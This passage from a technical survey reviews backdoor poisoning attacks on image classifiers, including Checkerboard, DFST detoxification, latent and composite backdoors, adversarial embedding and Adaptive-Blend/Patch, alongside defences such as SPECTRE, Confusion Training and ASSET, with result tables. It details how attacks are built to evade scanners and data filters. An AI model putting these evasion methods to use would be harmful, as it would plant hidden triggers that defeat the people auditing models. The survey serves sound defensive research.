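Sleeper Agent, Narcissus and the physical attacks all require the attacker to train at least one surrogate and run a long optimisation. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires neither. As in SIG, the attacker adds one fixed, faint pattern to randomly chosen target-class images and keeps their labels. Barni and colleagues chose SIG's sine wave by hand, whereas Yang and colleagues derive their pattern from general assumptions about photographs. The change it makes to an image should stand out as much as possible from the ways natural images differ from one another.

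This argument is about pixels, so the evidence that a network will learn the pattern comes from experiments. The attacker needs only some target-class images to alter and the knowledge that the task is to classify natural images.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.4% |
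| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.8% |

Yang and colleagues got these results without strengthening the trigger at test time. Models trained on clean data classified at most about 5% of triggered images as the target class, so the poison causes nearly all of the effect. The attack was weaker on transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 50% on one and 36% on another. On the larger photographs of IN-100, it required poisoning 40% of the target class, so it is a low-poison attack only by some measures.

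In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, Narcissus and Sleeper Agent both scored below 1% with 20 poisoned images and fainter changes than the original papers allowed. This mainly shows that they need a larger budget. With 500 images and settings from the original papers, Sleeper Agent reached 61% and Narcissus 50%. The Narcissus result is hard to reconcile with the 97% that Zeng and colleagues reported for only 25 images. The target classes differed, and the strength of the trigger at test time may have too. How well Narcissus works seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

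### Defences against Checkerboard

Yang and colleagues tested 19 published defences, and none reliably stopped the attack. Five of them train or repair a model, and these left the CIFAR-10 backdoor almost intact:

| Defence | What it does | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes on trusted images while shrinking neurons with large weights | 94.8% | 94.5% |
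| ANP | Removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in the weights | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| D3 | Pushes the weights away from their current values | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| ESTI | Separates suspicious examples by loss and gives them a harmless label | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Unlearns the examples with the lowest loss | 97.6% | 91.4% |

FT-SAM lowered the ASR by less than one point, even with 5% of the data as trusted images. Yang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor does not depend on a few neurons with large weights, which would leave FT-SAM with little to shrink. Poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean ones, and sometimes higher, which helps to explain why Anti-Backdoor Learning also failed.

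Methods that look for a backdoored class did no better. Neural Cleanse gave the CIFAR-10 model an anomaly index of 0.96, below its threshold of 2, and SCAn gave the target class a score of 0.48, below its threshold of about 7.4. PoisonSpot, a 2025 method designed to find clean-label poison, flagged 5% of the poisoned images and 74% of the clean ones, while ASSET flagged 25% and 39% respectively. FREAK, which looks for unusual frequencies in test images, did best among the detectors, but it missed about half of the triggered images and rejected 14% of the clean ones.

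Spectral Signatures found none of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, their small number alone could explain this. With 20 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, Tran and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the average features of the poisoned and clean images are almost 39 standard deviations apart. In IN-100, the required distance is less than four, yet the filter still found none of the 520 poisoned images. That result is better evidence that the poisoned and clean images overlap in feature space.

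Simple image processing was much more effective. Strong blurring cut the ASR to below 1% on CIFAR-10 and to 10–13% on IN-100, but lowered accuracy by about two points. JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced the ASR to below 1% on both datasets and barely affected accuracy on IN-100. Removing the finest detail with a frequency filter also stopped the attack on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues responded with an adaptive attack that used a modified pattern and, on CIFAR-10, 100 poisoned images instead of 20. Its ASR under strong blurring was between 51% and 71%, and at least 98% when they doubled the trigger's strength at test time. Heavier JPEG compression, at a quality of 50, limited the ASR to 3% at normal strength and 53% at double strength, but lowered accuracy by about five points. A defender can therefore still force the attacker to use a stronger trigger, which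 may be easier to notice.

For researchers who test defences, how quickly the poison can be made may matter more than the attack's exact success rate. It took less than 0.1 seconds, while the attacks that rely on surrogates or heavy optimisation generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (roughly 17 minutes to 28 hours). Computing time is no longer a good reason to test a defence only on BadNets and Blend. Testing with the original pattern alone could still be misleading, because a defence might pass just by compressing the images. The adapted version is also quick to make, so researchers can run both.

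## Backdoors tied to deep features when the attacker controls training

Sleeper Agent, Narcissus and Checkerboard affect a model only through its training data. An attacker who controls training can also check what the model has learned, retrain it, and remove anything that might expose the backdoor before delivering the model.

### The simplest cue that works

Even an attacker who controls training cannot decide which part of a trigger the model will learn if they train on poisoned data in the ordinary way. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, tried to use a sunset as the trigger. They altered images to look as if taken at sunset, gave them the target label and trained a model on them. The altered images differed from the originals in many ways, but all had a purplish tint, and the model learned the tint.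 Turning an ordinary image purple was then enough to activate the backdoor.

Training on an image changes the model little once it gives the image's label a high probability. The tint alone was enough for that, so the model never had to learn the subtler signs of a sunset. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoor learning in general as a shortcut, a separate rule that fits the poisoned images using only the trigger.

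A simple cue makes the backdoor easier to find with a scanner, a program that checks trained models. One scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), raises the activation of individual neurons on clean images and checks whether the predictions change. The response to a tint may depend on only a few neurons, so raising one of them can have the same effect as the trigger. ABS then reconstructs a trigger from that neuron, which can be a patch or a colour filter, and flags the model if the trigger works on most images. It detected the sunset backdoor by reconstructing a filter equivalent to the purple tint.

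### The Deep Feature Space Trojan

In the Deep Feature Space Trojan (DFST) attack, Cheng and colleagues kept the sunset trigger and added a way to stop the model from relying on simple cues. The attacker applies the trigger with a CycleGAN, a generative model that converts images from one collection into the style of another. The CycleGAN changes each image differently, so the attacker's secret is the generator rather than a fixed pattern.

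The attacker first trains the classifier on mislabelled sunset images until the ASR is high. A second phase, which Cheng and colleagues call detoxification, repeats these steps:

1. Compare each neuron's activation on clean images and on their sunset versions. The neurons that respond much more strongly to the sunset versions probably carry the backdoor.
2. Train another generative model to add whatever those neurons respond to, while keeping the images close to the originals. In the first round, this mainly adds a tint.
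3. Put the new images in the training set with their correct labels and retrain.

The attacker stops when the second generator can no longer find a cue that activates the backdoor.

Suppose an image has two features, a tint and a subtler sign of a sunset, each 0 or 1. Clean images are at (0,0) and sunset images at (1,1), so the tint alone separates them. The attacker then adds correctly labelled images at (1,0). These have the same tint as the sunset images but different labels, so the model also has to use the second feature. If that feature is simple too, the attacker repeats the process for it in the next round.

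Cheng and colleagues found that, in a traffic-sign model, fewer neurons responded abnormally to the trigger with each round, especially in the early layers. The number of neurons from which they could reconstruct a working cue fell even faster.

The attack barely affected clean accuracy, except on faces:

| Dataset | Networks | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
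| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 91.4–92.5% | 91.6–93.0% | 97.8–98.5% |
| German traffic signs | 3 | 96.3–97.3% | 96.6–96.9% | 98.9–99.9% |
| Faces (20 people) | 2 | 81.9–83.1% | 79.4–80.7% | 85.2–92.0% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 1 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% |

Cheng and colleagues measured these figures on 200 test images per model, before detoxification. After detoxification, the ASR was still at least 97% for the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models. They report no results after detoxification for faces or ImageNet, so the 99.0% comes from a model that might still have relied on a simple cue.

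The sunset style is also less subtle than it sounds, since clean CIFAR-10 models correctly classified only 55–61% of the sunset images. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the lack of sunsets in the training data. They argue that the images look natural to people but did not test this on anyone.

### What the scanners missed

Cheng and colleagues state that three scanners failed to detect the attack. The main text refers readers to a code repository for the details, though an appendix also gives the results.

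Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger, gave the nine models anomaly indices between 1.31 and 1.92, all below its detection threshold of 2. The sunset style changes the whole image, so a pixel pattern with the same effect has to be large.

ABS flagged five of the nine models before detoxification and none afterwards. This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence that detoxification works, but it covers only those five models. ABS missed the other four, including both face models and the ImageNet model, even before detoxification.

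The third scanner, Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), learns a set of test images from a large collection of clean and backdoored models. The two kinds of model should respond to these images differently. Cheng and colleagues trained ULP on 500 clean and 500 backdoored models from a public collection, which included no examples of DFST, then tried it on only three DFST models. It detected none of them. They considered it too slow to make enough DFST models to train ULP properly, since detoxification took between one and two and a half hours for each.

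Scanners can also search for triggers beyond pixels, and the 2022 method of Wang and colleagues searches in deep features too. They found that the features of triggered inputs lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface in feature space, and used this to narrow the search. The earlier failures therefore show the limits of three scanners and do not establish how well newer ones would do.

Simple image processing did not help much either. On two traffic-sign models, flipping the image or moderately changing its brightness, colour or contrast left the ASR at 97% or more. Heavy noise reduced it to 71% on one model, but also cut clean accuracy from 92% to 65%. Cheng and colleagues did not report tests of blurring or JPEG compression, which had worked against Checkerboard's original pattern.

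### Backdoors that survive transfer learning

Transfer learning replaces a public model's last layer, which removes any link between a trigger and one of the old classes. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an attack, which they call a latent backdoor, that survives this change because it acts on an earlier layer.

In one of their tests, the attacker wants American traffic-sign systems to see a stop sign wherever the trigger appears. The attacker publishes a network trained on German signs, known as the teacher. To prepare it, they take a few photographs of an American stop sign and compute a small square trigger that gives other images similar features at some layer $K$. They then retrain the teacher to minimise

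$$\ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\varphi_K(T(x)) - \bar\varphi_t\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\varphi_K$ is the output of layer $K$ and $\bar\varphi_t$ is the average output for the stop-sign photographs. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second moves triggered images towards the features of a stop sign, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Finally, the attacker puts back the original last layer, so the published teacher has no class for American stop signs.

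The backdoor becomes active when a developer uses the teacher to train a student model that does have this class. If the developer freezes at least the first $K$ layers, those layers give almost the same output for a triggered image as for a real stop sign, so a student that recognises stop signs will usually classify both as stop signs. In feature collision, the attacker instead changes the images to suit an unmodified network.

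The stop-sign attack had an ASR of 100% with photographs taken on ordinary phones, or 67% on average when the attacker used only one photograph. In the main experiments on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, the attacker used at most 50 images of the target class, and the ASR ranged from 96.6% to 100%. Clean accuracy was normal in every task except face recognition, where it was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a student of a clean teacher. A developer who tried several teachers might notice the difference.

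Neural Cleanse cannot find the backdoor in the teacher because the teacher has no output for the target class. Yao and colleagues also ran it on the student, which does have that class, and the pattern it recovered looked very different from the real trigger. They do not give an anomaly index, so it is unclear whether the method would still have flagged the right class.

A developer can remove this backdoor by retraining more of the network. When Yao and colleagues retrained any layer before layer $K$, the ASR fell to zero. But people often use transfer learning because they have little data, and retraining more layers on the same small dataset lowered accuracy. The developer also does not know $K$, and the attacker can recommend how many layers to freeze, as honest model publishers do.

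### Triggers made of ordinary features

*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) makes the trigger a combination of things the model already recognises. A face-recognition model might identify two people correctly when they appear separately, but name a third person when they appear together. One of the paper's object detectors reported a traffic light when shown a person holding an umbrella overhead.

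They had the same problem with simple cues. For CIFAR-10, they joined half of an airplane picture to half of an automobile picture and labelled the result "bird". The attack success rate was 98.4%, but the model had learned to recognise the straight edge where the two halves met. ABS reconstructed this edge as a trigger, and the reconstructed trigger worked on every image in the test.

Their solution, similar to detoxification, was to add correctly labelled pictures made by joining two half-images from the same class, so that the edge appeared in every class and no longer predicted "bird". The best patch ABS could then reconstruct worked on 22% of images, compared with 24% for a clean model. Hiding the backdoor this way also lowered the ASR by almost 18 percentage points, to 80.8%.

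Neural Cleanse did not detect the attack on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. Its anomaly indices were 1.26 and 1.60, close to the clean models' 1.37 and 1.57. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the scan had not finished after four days. Lin and colleagues tested ABS only on CIFAR-10, so the evidence that the attack evades scanners comes from two of their seven tasks.

They report an average ASR of 76.5% over all seven tasks and a 0.5-point loss in clean accuracy. This average is hard to interpret because it mixes success rates from four classification tasks with average precision, a different measure, from three object-detection tasks. The classification success rates were between 81% and 89%. In these tests the inputs contained only the trigger combination. A test closer to the usual definition of ASR added the two trigger faces to a picture of someone else, and the attack succeeded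 82% of the time.

A later defence did detect the CIFAR-10 attack. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly features occur together. Its anomaly index exceeded the threshold only for the "bird" class. This approach makes sense for finding composite backdoors, since the individual features are ordinary and only their combination is unusual.

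### Making poisoned and clean features look alike

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, kept a simple trigger, a white square on mislabelled images, and changed how the model represents it. Their attack, adversarial embedding, trains the classifier together with a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator $D$ learns to predict from an image's deep features whether the image carries the trigger. The classifier minimises

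$$\ell\big(y, f(x)\big) - \lambda\,\ell_D\big(D(\varphi(x)), b(x)\big),$$

where $b(x)$ is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and $\ell_D$ is the discriminator's loss. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's own loss falls when the discriminator makes more mistakes. Training therefore pushes the poisoned and clean features together while keeping the predictions the attacker wants, which removes the latent separation that many defences rely on.

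Tan and Shokri poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, then ran two filters on it. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against a new model trained on the filtered data.

| Filter | Features from an ordinary backdoored model | Features from a model with adversarial embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 1.9% | 96.2% |

Against adversarial embedding, Spectral Signatures left 47% of the poisoned images in the data. Deleting the same number of images from the class at random would have left about 54%, so the filter was only slightly better than chance.

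However, these results involve an unusual defender, who has the poisoned data but filters them with the attacker's model. In Tran and colleagues' method, the defender first trains a network on the data. The discriminator would then have no influence on that network, and the poison would be ordinary mislabelled images with a white square. The middle column is a better guide to that case.

The experiment shows that a backdoored model need not have separate groups of poisoned and clean features. This matters to someone who has only the delivered model. For example, pruning completely removed the backdoor from one of the CIFAR-10 models only after clean accuracy had dropped to 20%.

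### What "feature-space attack" means

Cheng and colleagues formally define a feature-space attack as one where the difference $\Delta(T(x), x)$ between an image $x$ and its triggered version $T(x)$ is not constant, meaning that the change to the pixels depends on the image. The definition does not mention deep features.

This definition covers DFST, WaNet's warping and any other trigger that varies between images. Read literally, it also covers many fixed triggers. If $\Delta$ means subtraction, BadNets qualifies because a white patch changes a black pixel a lot and a white pixel not at all. Blend also qualifies, since its difference is $\alpha(k-x)$. SIG would be one of the few exceptions, because it adds the same wave to every image. Cheng and colleagues seem to accept a definition this broad, because they describe existing pixel-space attacks as instances of feature-space attacks. But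 because the definition includes BadNets, it cannot explain why scanners that detect BadNets miss DFST.

Other researchers use the term more narrowly, but in different ways. Wang and colleagues apply it to triggers with no fixed pixel pattern, such as warping or a generated style. When Lin and colleagues discuss ABS, they use "feature space trigger" to mean an image filter, as opposed to a patch. Li and colleagues include the latent backdoor in their feature-space group, even though its trigger is a fixed square.

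Much of the confusion comes from using one name for the trigger's appearance and for what the attacker does to the model's features. The two can differ:

| Attack | Appearance of the trigger | Effect on deep features |
|---|---|---|
| DFST | A style that changes each image differently | Retraining makes the model rely on less simple features |
| Latent backdoor | A fixed square | Triggered images get the features of the target class |
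| Composite backdoor | Any suitable combination of familiar objects | The backdoor reuses features of existing classes |
| Adversarial embedding | A fixed square | Poisoned and clean features overlap |

The latent backdoor and adversarial embedding have the simplest triggers in the table, but their training objectives act most directly on deep features. A scanner that can handle a varying style might still fail on either attack.

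### Which defences these attacks test

All four attacks are fair tests of defences that start from a finished model, because an attacker who controls training can prepare the model for any of these defences before delivering it. They include scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS, and repair methods such as fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation.

Attacks in which the attacker controls training are not fair tests of methods that filter training data, because the victim never sees the poisoned examples. A developer who downloads a teacher model with a latent backdoor trains the student on clean data, so a filter that finds nothing there has worked correctly. The same is true if a customer sends clean data to a dishonest contractor and then checks their own copy. Qi and colleagues leave adversarial embedding and similar attacks out of their study of data poisoning for this reason.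 Abbasi and colleagues recommend that people who use outside models check the models' origins and audit their weights, in addition to cleaning data.

Researchers sometimes make the opposite mismatch by giving the defender control of training. Li and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning against DFST, the latent backdoor and the composite attack by putting poisoned examples into a dataset and letting the defender train on it, so the attacker could not detoxify the model or adjust its inner layers. The network's loss on the DFST examples fell almost to zero within two passes through the data, as it would if the network had learned a simple cue like the purple tint. They did not check which cue it had learned, but their experiment tests the defence against mislabelled sunset images, not the complete DFST attack.

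## Poisoned data that does not form its own cluster

Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding changes the training objective so that poisoned and clean features overlap. An attacker who controls only the data cannot do this, because the victim trains the network. Qi and colleagues asked whether such an attacker's poisoned images must separate from clean ones in deep-feature space. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all rely on this separation, since each looks for a distinct group of poisoned images within a class.

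Qi and colleagues plotted the deep features of CIFAR-10 networks under nine existing attacks, two of them clean-label, and saw poisoned and clean samples form separate groups every time. This gave good reason to think that the separation was unavoidable.

### Why poisoned images separate

Qi and colleagues suggest that the network learns too strong a signal for the trigger. For the network to classify a triggered truck as a bird, that signal has to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like a truck. Only poisoned images carry the signal, so when it is very strong, it separates them from the real birds.

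Their other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut rule, recognising triggered trucks from the trigger alone. This task is almost unrelated to recognising real birds, and ordinary training does not reward the network for giving similar features to images it classifies by unrelated rules.

Suppose a classifier adds two deep features, one for natural content and one for the trigger, and labels an image "bird" if the sum is positive. Real birds are at (4,0) and ordinary trucks at (−4,0). A triggered truck labelled "bird" in the training data needs a trigger value above 4 to be classified as a bird, and training keeps raising that value to reduce the loss, perhaps to 10. The poisoned trucks are then at (−4,10), far from the real birds, and the trigger alone determines their classification.

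Suppose some triggered trucks keep the label "truck". With a trigger value of 10, the network misclassifies all of these, so training pushes the value down. If it falls below 4, the network no longer gives the mislabelled trucks their assigned label. No single value works for both groups, so the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each picture.

### Two adaptive attacks

Qi and colleagues built two attacks on this idea, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. In both, the attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes, gives some of them the target label and leaves the rest correctly labelled. Training on the correctly labelled images discourages the model from learning a strong trigger signal. It also breaks the shortcut rule, because the trigger no longer predicts the label. The attacker chooses at random which images to mislabel, so the exceptions follow no simple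 rule either.

These exceptions also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker triggers in training than at test time, so the trigger in a test image is stronger than in any of the exceptions. The training triggers also vary from image to image, which should scatter the poisoned images in feature space.

The attacks are feature-level because they are designed to change where poisoned images lie in deep-feature space. The images that create the backdoor have wrong labels, so the attacks are not clean-label, and Turner and colleagues' inspection method might still find some of these images.

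Tang and colleagues had already used correctly labelled exceptions in TaCT, the attack that led them to design SCAn. TaCT's trigger works only on images from one source class, and triggered images from certain other classes keep their correct labels. The poisoned images still formed a separate group, likely because the network can fit TaCT with a fairly simple rule that combines the trigger and the source class.

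### What the filters found on CIFAR-10

The main tests used ResNet-20, a small network with 64 deep features. Each attack put 150 poisoned images, 0.3% of the training set, in the target class, not counting any correctly labelled exceptions. Qi and colleagues ran each filter, retrained a network on the remaining data and averaged the results of three runs.

The elimination rate is the share of those 150 images that a filter deletes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean images that it deletes by mistake. The silhouette score, which Activation Clustering also uses, here compares the truly poisoned images with the clean ones. Let $a$ be an image's average distance to the other images in its own group, poisoned or clean, and $b$ its average distance to the images in the other group. Its score is

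$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An image with $a=2$ and $b=8$ scores 0.75, while one with $a=4$ and $b=4.4$ scores 0.09. The table gives the average score for the target class.

| Attack | ASR without a defence | SPECTRE's elimination rate | ASR after SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
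| ISSBA | 95.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Label-consistent (CL) | 93.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

SPECTRE was the best of the four filters against the earlier attacks. Activation Clustering and SCAn gave inconsistent results on those attacks and detected none of the poisoned images in the adaptive ones. Spectral Signatures removed 13% of the poisoned images for Adaptive-Blend and 10% for Adaptive-Patch. Deleting the same number of images from the class at random would have removed about 4% of them, so a weak signal remained.

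The tests favoured the defender. Qi and colleagues gave Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE the number of poisoned images to expect, and where data augmentation affected a result, they reported whichever version was better for the defence. SPECTRE deletes a fixed number of images, which kept its sacrifice rate at or below 0.5% even against Adaptive-Patch, where every image it deleted was clean.

The adaptive attacks altered more images in total, because they included the exceptions as well as the 150. This does not explain their success, because SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the poisoned data when Qi and colleagues doubled the amount for the earlier attacks other than TaCT.

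### Correct labels do not hide the poison

SPECTRE removed all of the label-consistent attack's poisoned images, and Spectral Signatures removed 94%. Correct labels make no difference to these filters, which use only the variation of features within a class. Turner and colleagues found that the attack also makes the network depend on the trigger, and Qi and colleagues attribute the separation of poisoned from clean data to this dependence.

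Results for other clean-label attacks are mixed. *ASSET* reports that SPECTRE found 99.8% of label-consistent poison and 99.4% of Sleeper Agent poison when each made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. It also reports an ASR of 100% after the label-consistent poison was removed, which is hard to believe because only about one poisoned image was left. SPECTRE found none of the 25 Narcissus images, but their correct labels may not be the main reason, because it also found only two of 25 mislabelled BadNets images and none of 25 mislabelled Blend images.

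### Which part of the attack matters

Using less poison is not enough to avoid SPECTRE in this setting. When Qi and colleagues ran ordinary Blend with only 50 images, the filter still removed 84% of them. They also tested the two parts of Adaptive-Blend separately:

| Version | ASR without a defence | SPECTRE's elimination rate | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
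| Varied, weaker training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Correctly labelled exceptions only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The exceptions do most to hide the poison, but they lower the ASR when used without the changes to the trigger. Adding still more of them reduced SPECTRE's elimination rate to zero, but also reduced the ASR without a defence to 57%. In a similar control for Adaptive-Patch, which kept the varied triggers but left out the exceptions, SPECTRE removed 95% of the poison.

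### Limits of the counter-examples

The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when the poison grew to about 1,000 mislabelled images, or 2% of the training set. Qi and colleagues explain that the trigger becomes so common in the data that the network learns a strong signal for it, despite the triggered images that keep their correct labels.

Some separation also remains at 150 images. Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, using labels for which images were poisoned, to find the flat boundary that best divided them from the clean ones. The two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. A real defender does not have these labels, so the test does not provide a detector. It does show that the attacks do not make poisoned and clean images indistinguishable. Whether an attacker who controls only the data can do so is an open question.

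Results on other data are less clear. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all the poison of two ordinary attacks and none from their adaptive versions. On German traffic signs it also removed none of the adaptive poison, but it did no better against ordinary Blend, Dynamic or TaCT, so its failure there is weak evidence that the adaptive attacks are harder to detect. On the same signs, Spectral Signatures removed 43% of the Adaptive-Blend poison along with 18% of the clean images, and 74% of the Adaptive-Patch poison along with 25% of the clean images.

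The results also depend on the network. On VGG-16, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the poison from each adaptive attack, while SPECTRE removed none. Qi and colleagues had SPECTRE delete images only from the class it ranked most suspicious, whereas Spectral Signatures deletes some from every class. SPECTRE may therefore have deleted images from the wrong class on VGG-16, even though the poison was partly detectable in the right one.

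Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested the same attacks on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many weights as their ResNet-20. SPECTRE removed 78% of the Adaptive-Patch poison and 90% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, and retraining reduced the ASR to 1.1% and 3.9%. They attribute the difference to stronger separation in the larger network. SPECTRE also deleted about 2% of the clean images in these tests, compared with 0.5% before, so a higher limit on deletions probably helped. On traffic signs, it again found none of the poison.

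The 6.9% and 0% figures therefore come from one small network on one dataset. They are enough to disprove the claim that poisoned data must form its own cluster, but a defender can choose which network to use for filtering, and a larger one may expose the same poison.

Some other defences still work against backdoors that evade these filters. In Qi and colleagues' own tests, Neural Attention Distillation cut the ASR to 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch, though clean accuracy fell by about ten points. Neural Cleanse almost removed the Adaptive-Patch backdoor but left Adaptive-Blend with an ASR of 72%. Abbasi and colleagues describe feature-based filters as effective against many dirty-label, patch-style attacks. Adaptive-Patch is an attack of this type but can still evade them, so the type of label and trigger does not determine whether a filter will work.

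### Confusion Training

The four filters examine a network after ordinary training and rely on the poison standing out. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, which is control over how the data are used after the attacker supplies them. The defender can train a network purely to expose poison, even if that network is useless for anything else.

Their method, Confusion Training, needs a small set of trusted images. The defender starts with a network trained on the untrusted data, then continues training on those data together with trusted images that have random wrong labels. If $x$ is an untrusted image with label $y$, and $x'$ is a trusted image with wrong label $y^*$, the loss is

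$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,\ell\big(f(x'),y^*\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is large enough to give the wrong labels more weight. The defender draws new wrong labels at every step so that the network cannot memorise them.

This training destroys the link between natural content and labels, so the network no longer classifies an ordinary picture of a bird as "bird". But the trusted images do not contain the trigger, so the link between the trigger and "bird" survives. The defender flags the training images whose labels the network still predicts. Removing the images with the highest loss before repeating the process concentrates the poison and makes the next round more accurate.

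With 2,000 trusted images, Confusion Training worked against both adaptive attacks:

| Dataset | Attack | Poison found | Clean images flagged | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Traffic signs | Adaptive-Blend | 98.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Adaptive-Patch | 94.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

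It also found all the poisoned images from the label-consistent and SIG attacks on CIFAR-10. With only 250 trusted images, it found 93% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 84% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, but it also flagged around a fifth of the clean images. Retrained networks were still about 92% accurate. The trusted images do not need labels, because the network trained on the untrusted data can label them well enough.

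Confusion Training was unstable on VGG-16 and on the much deeper DenseNet-121. It also assumes that a network can still learn the backdoor when the images' natural content no longer predicts their labels. Narcissus may violate this assumption because its trigger resembles features of the target class. In *ASSET*'s tests, Confusion Training found none of the Narcissus poison.

### ASSET and later detectors

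ASSET forces the two groups apart by training in opposite directions on trusted and untrusted images. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{untrusted}}[\ell].$$

Clean images resemble the trusted ones, so the two terms roughly cancel for them. The second term mainly determines what happens to poisoned images, and it raises their loss. If poison is rare, though, the second term acts almost entirely on clean images. ASSET therefore uses a small extra network to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch and raises the loss only on those.

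On CIFAR-10, ASSET detected at least 90% of the poisoned samples in each of seven attacks. It detected 92% for Narcissus, whose attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. The tests did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, so ASSET's success against them is plausible but unproven.

The evaluation of ASSET included attackers who knew how the defence worked and altered their poison to lower its loss. An attacker with full knowledge of the defender's data and networks cut the detection rate for BadNets from 99.5% to 61%, and the attack success rate after filtering was 58%. When the defender used a different architecture from the one the attacker expected, ASSET still found at least 83% of the poison in every attack. Poisoning ten of the 1,000 images in ASSET's trusted set was also enough to make detection ineffective.

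*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does not need trusted images. Hou, Luo and colleagues found that poisoned images can be distinct in an early or middle layer of a network but hard to tell from clean ones by the last layer, so FLARE collects unusual activations from all hidden layers before looking for clusters. It then treats the more tightly packed of two clusters as poison, assuming that poisoned images share trigger features. Varied triggers could weaken that assumption. The main experiments poisoned 10% of the training set and left out both adaptive attacks, which rely on much lower rates, so they do not show whether looking at more layers solves the problem.

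*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports strong results against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10. Its detector is designed to separate signs of a backdoor from the target class's ordinary features. The paper also tests a new variant of the attack that uses the target class's own content to make that separation harder, and reports that detection remained highly effective.

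## How defences score against these attacks

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce one attack or one defence. A few studies run several defences against several kinds of attack on the same data, so they can test whether clean-label and feature-level attacks are harder to stop than BadNets. These attacks are harder for some defences to stop and easier for others, and the amount of poisoned data matters as much as the kind of attack.

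### Ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2021

When Li and colleagues introduced Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), they compared it with three methods that repair a model after training: fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and Mode Connectivity Repair (MCR). MCR trains a continuous path of models starting from the backdoored one, then picks a safer model from that path. The table shows the ASR that remained after each defence.

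| Group | Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | BadNets | 100% | 99.98% | 3.3% | 3.56% | 3.04% |
| Dirty-label | Trojan | 100% | 66.9% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Dirty-label | Blend | 100% | 85.6% | 31.9% | 4.6% | 16.2% |
| Dirty-label | Dynamic | 100% | 87.2% | 26.9% | 22.5% | 18.5% |
| Clean-label | SIG | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
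| Clean-label | Label-consistent (CL) | 99.8% | 54.95% | 19.9% | 16.11% | 0% |
| Feature-space | Feature collision | 88.5% | 69.9% | 44.4% | 58.68% | 0.08% |
| Feature-space | DFST | 99.8% | 78.1% | 39.2% | 35.21% | 5.33% |
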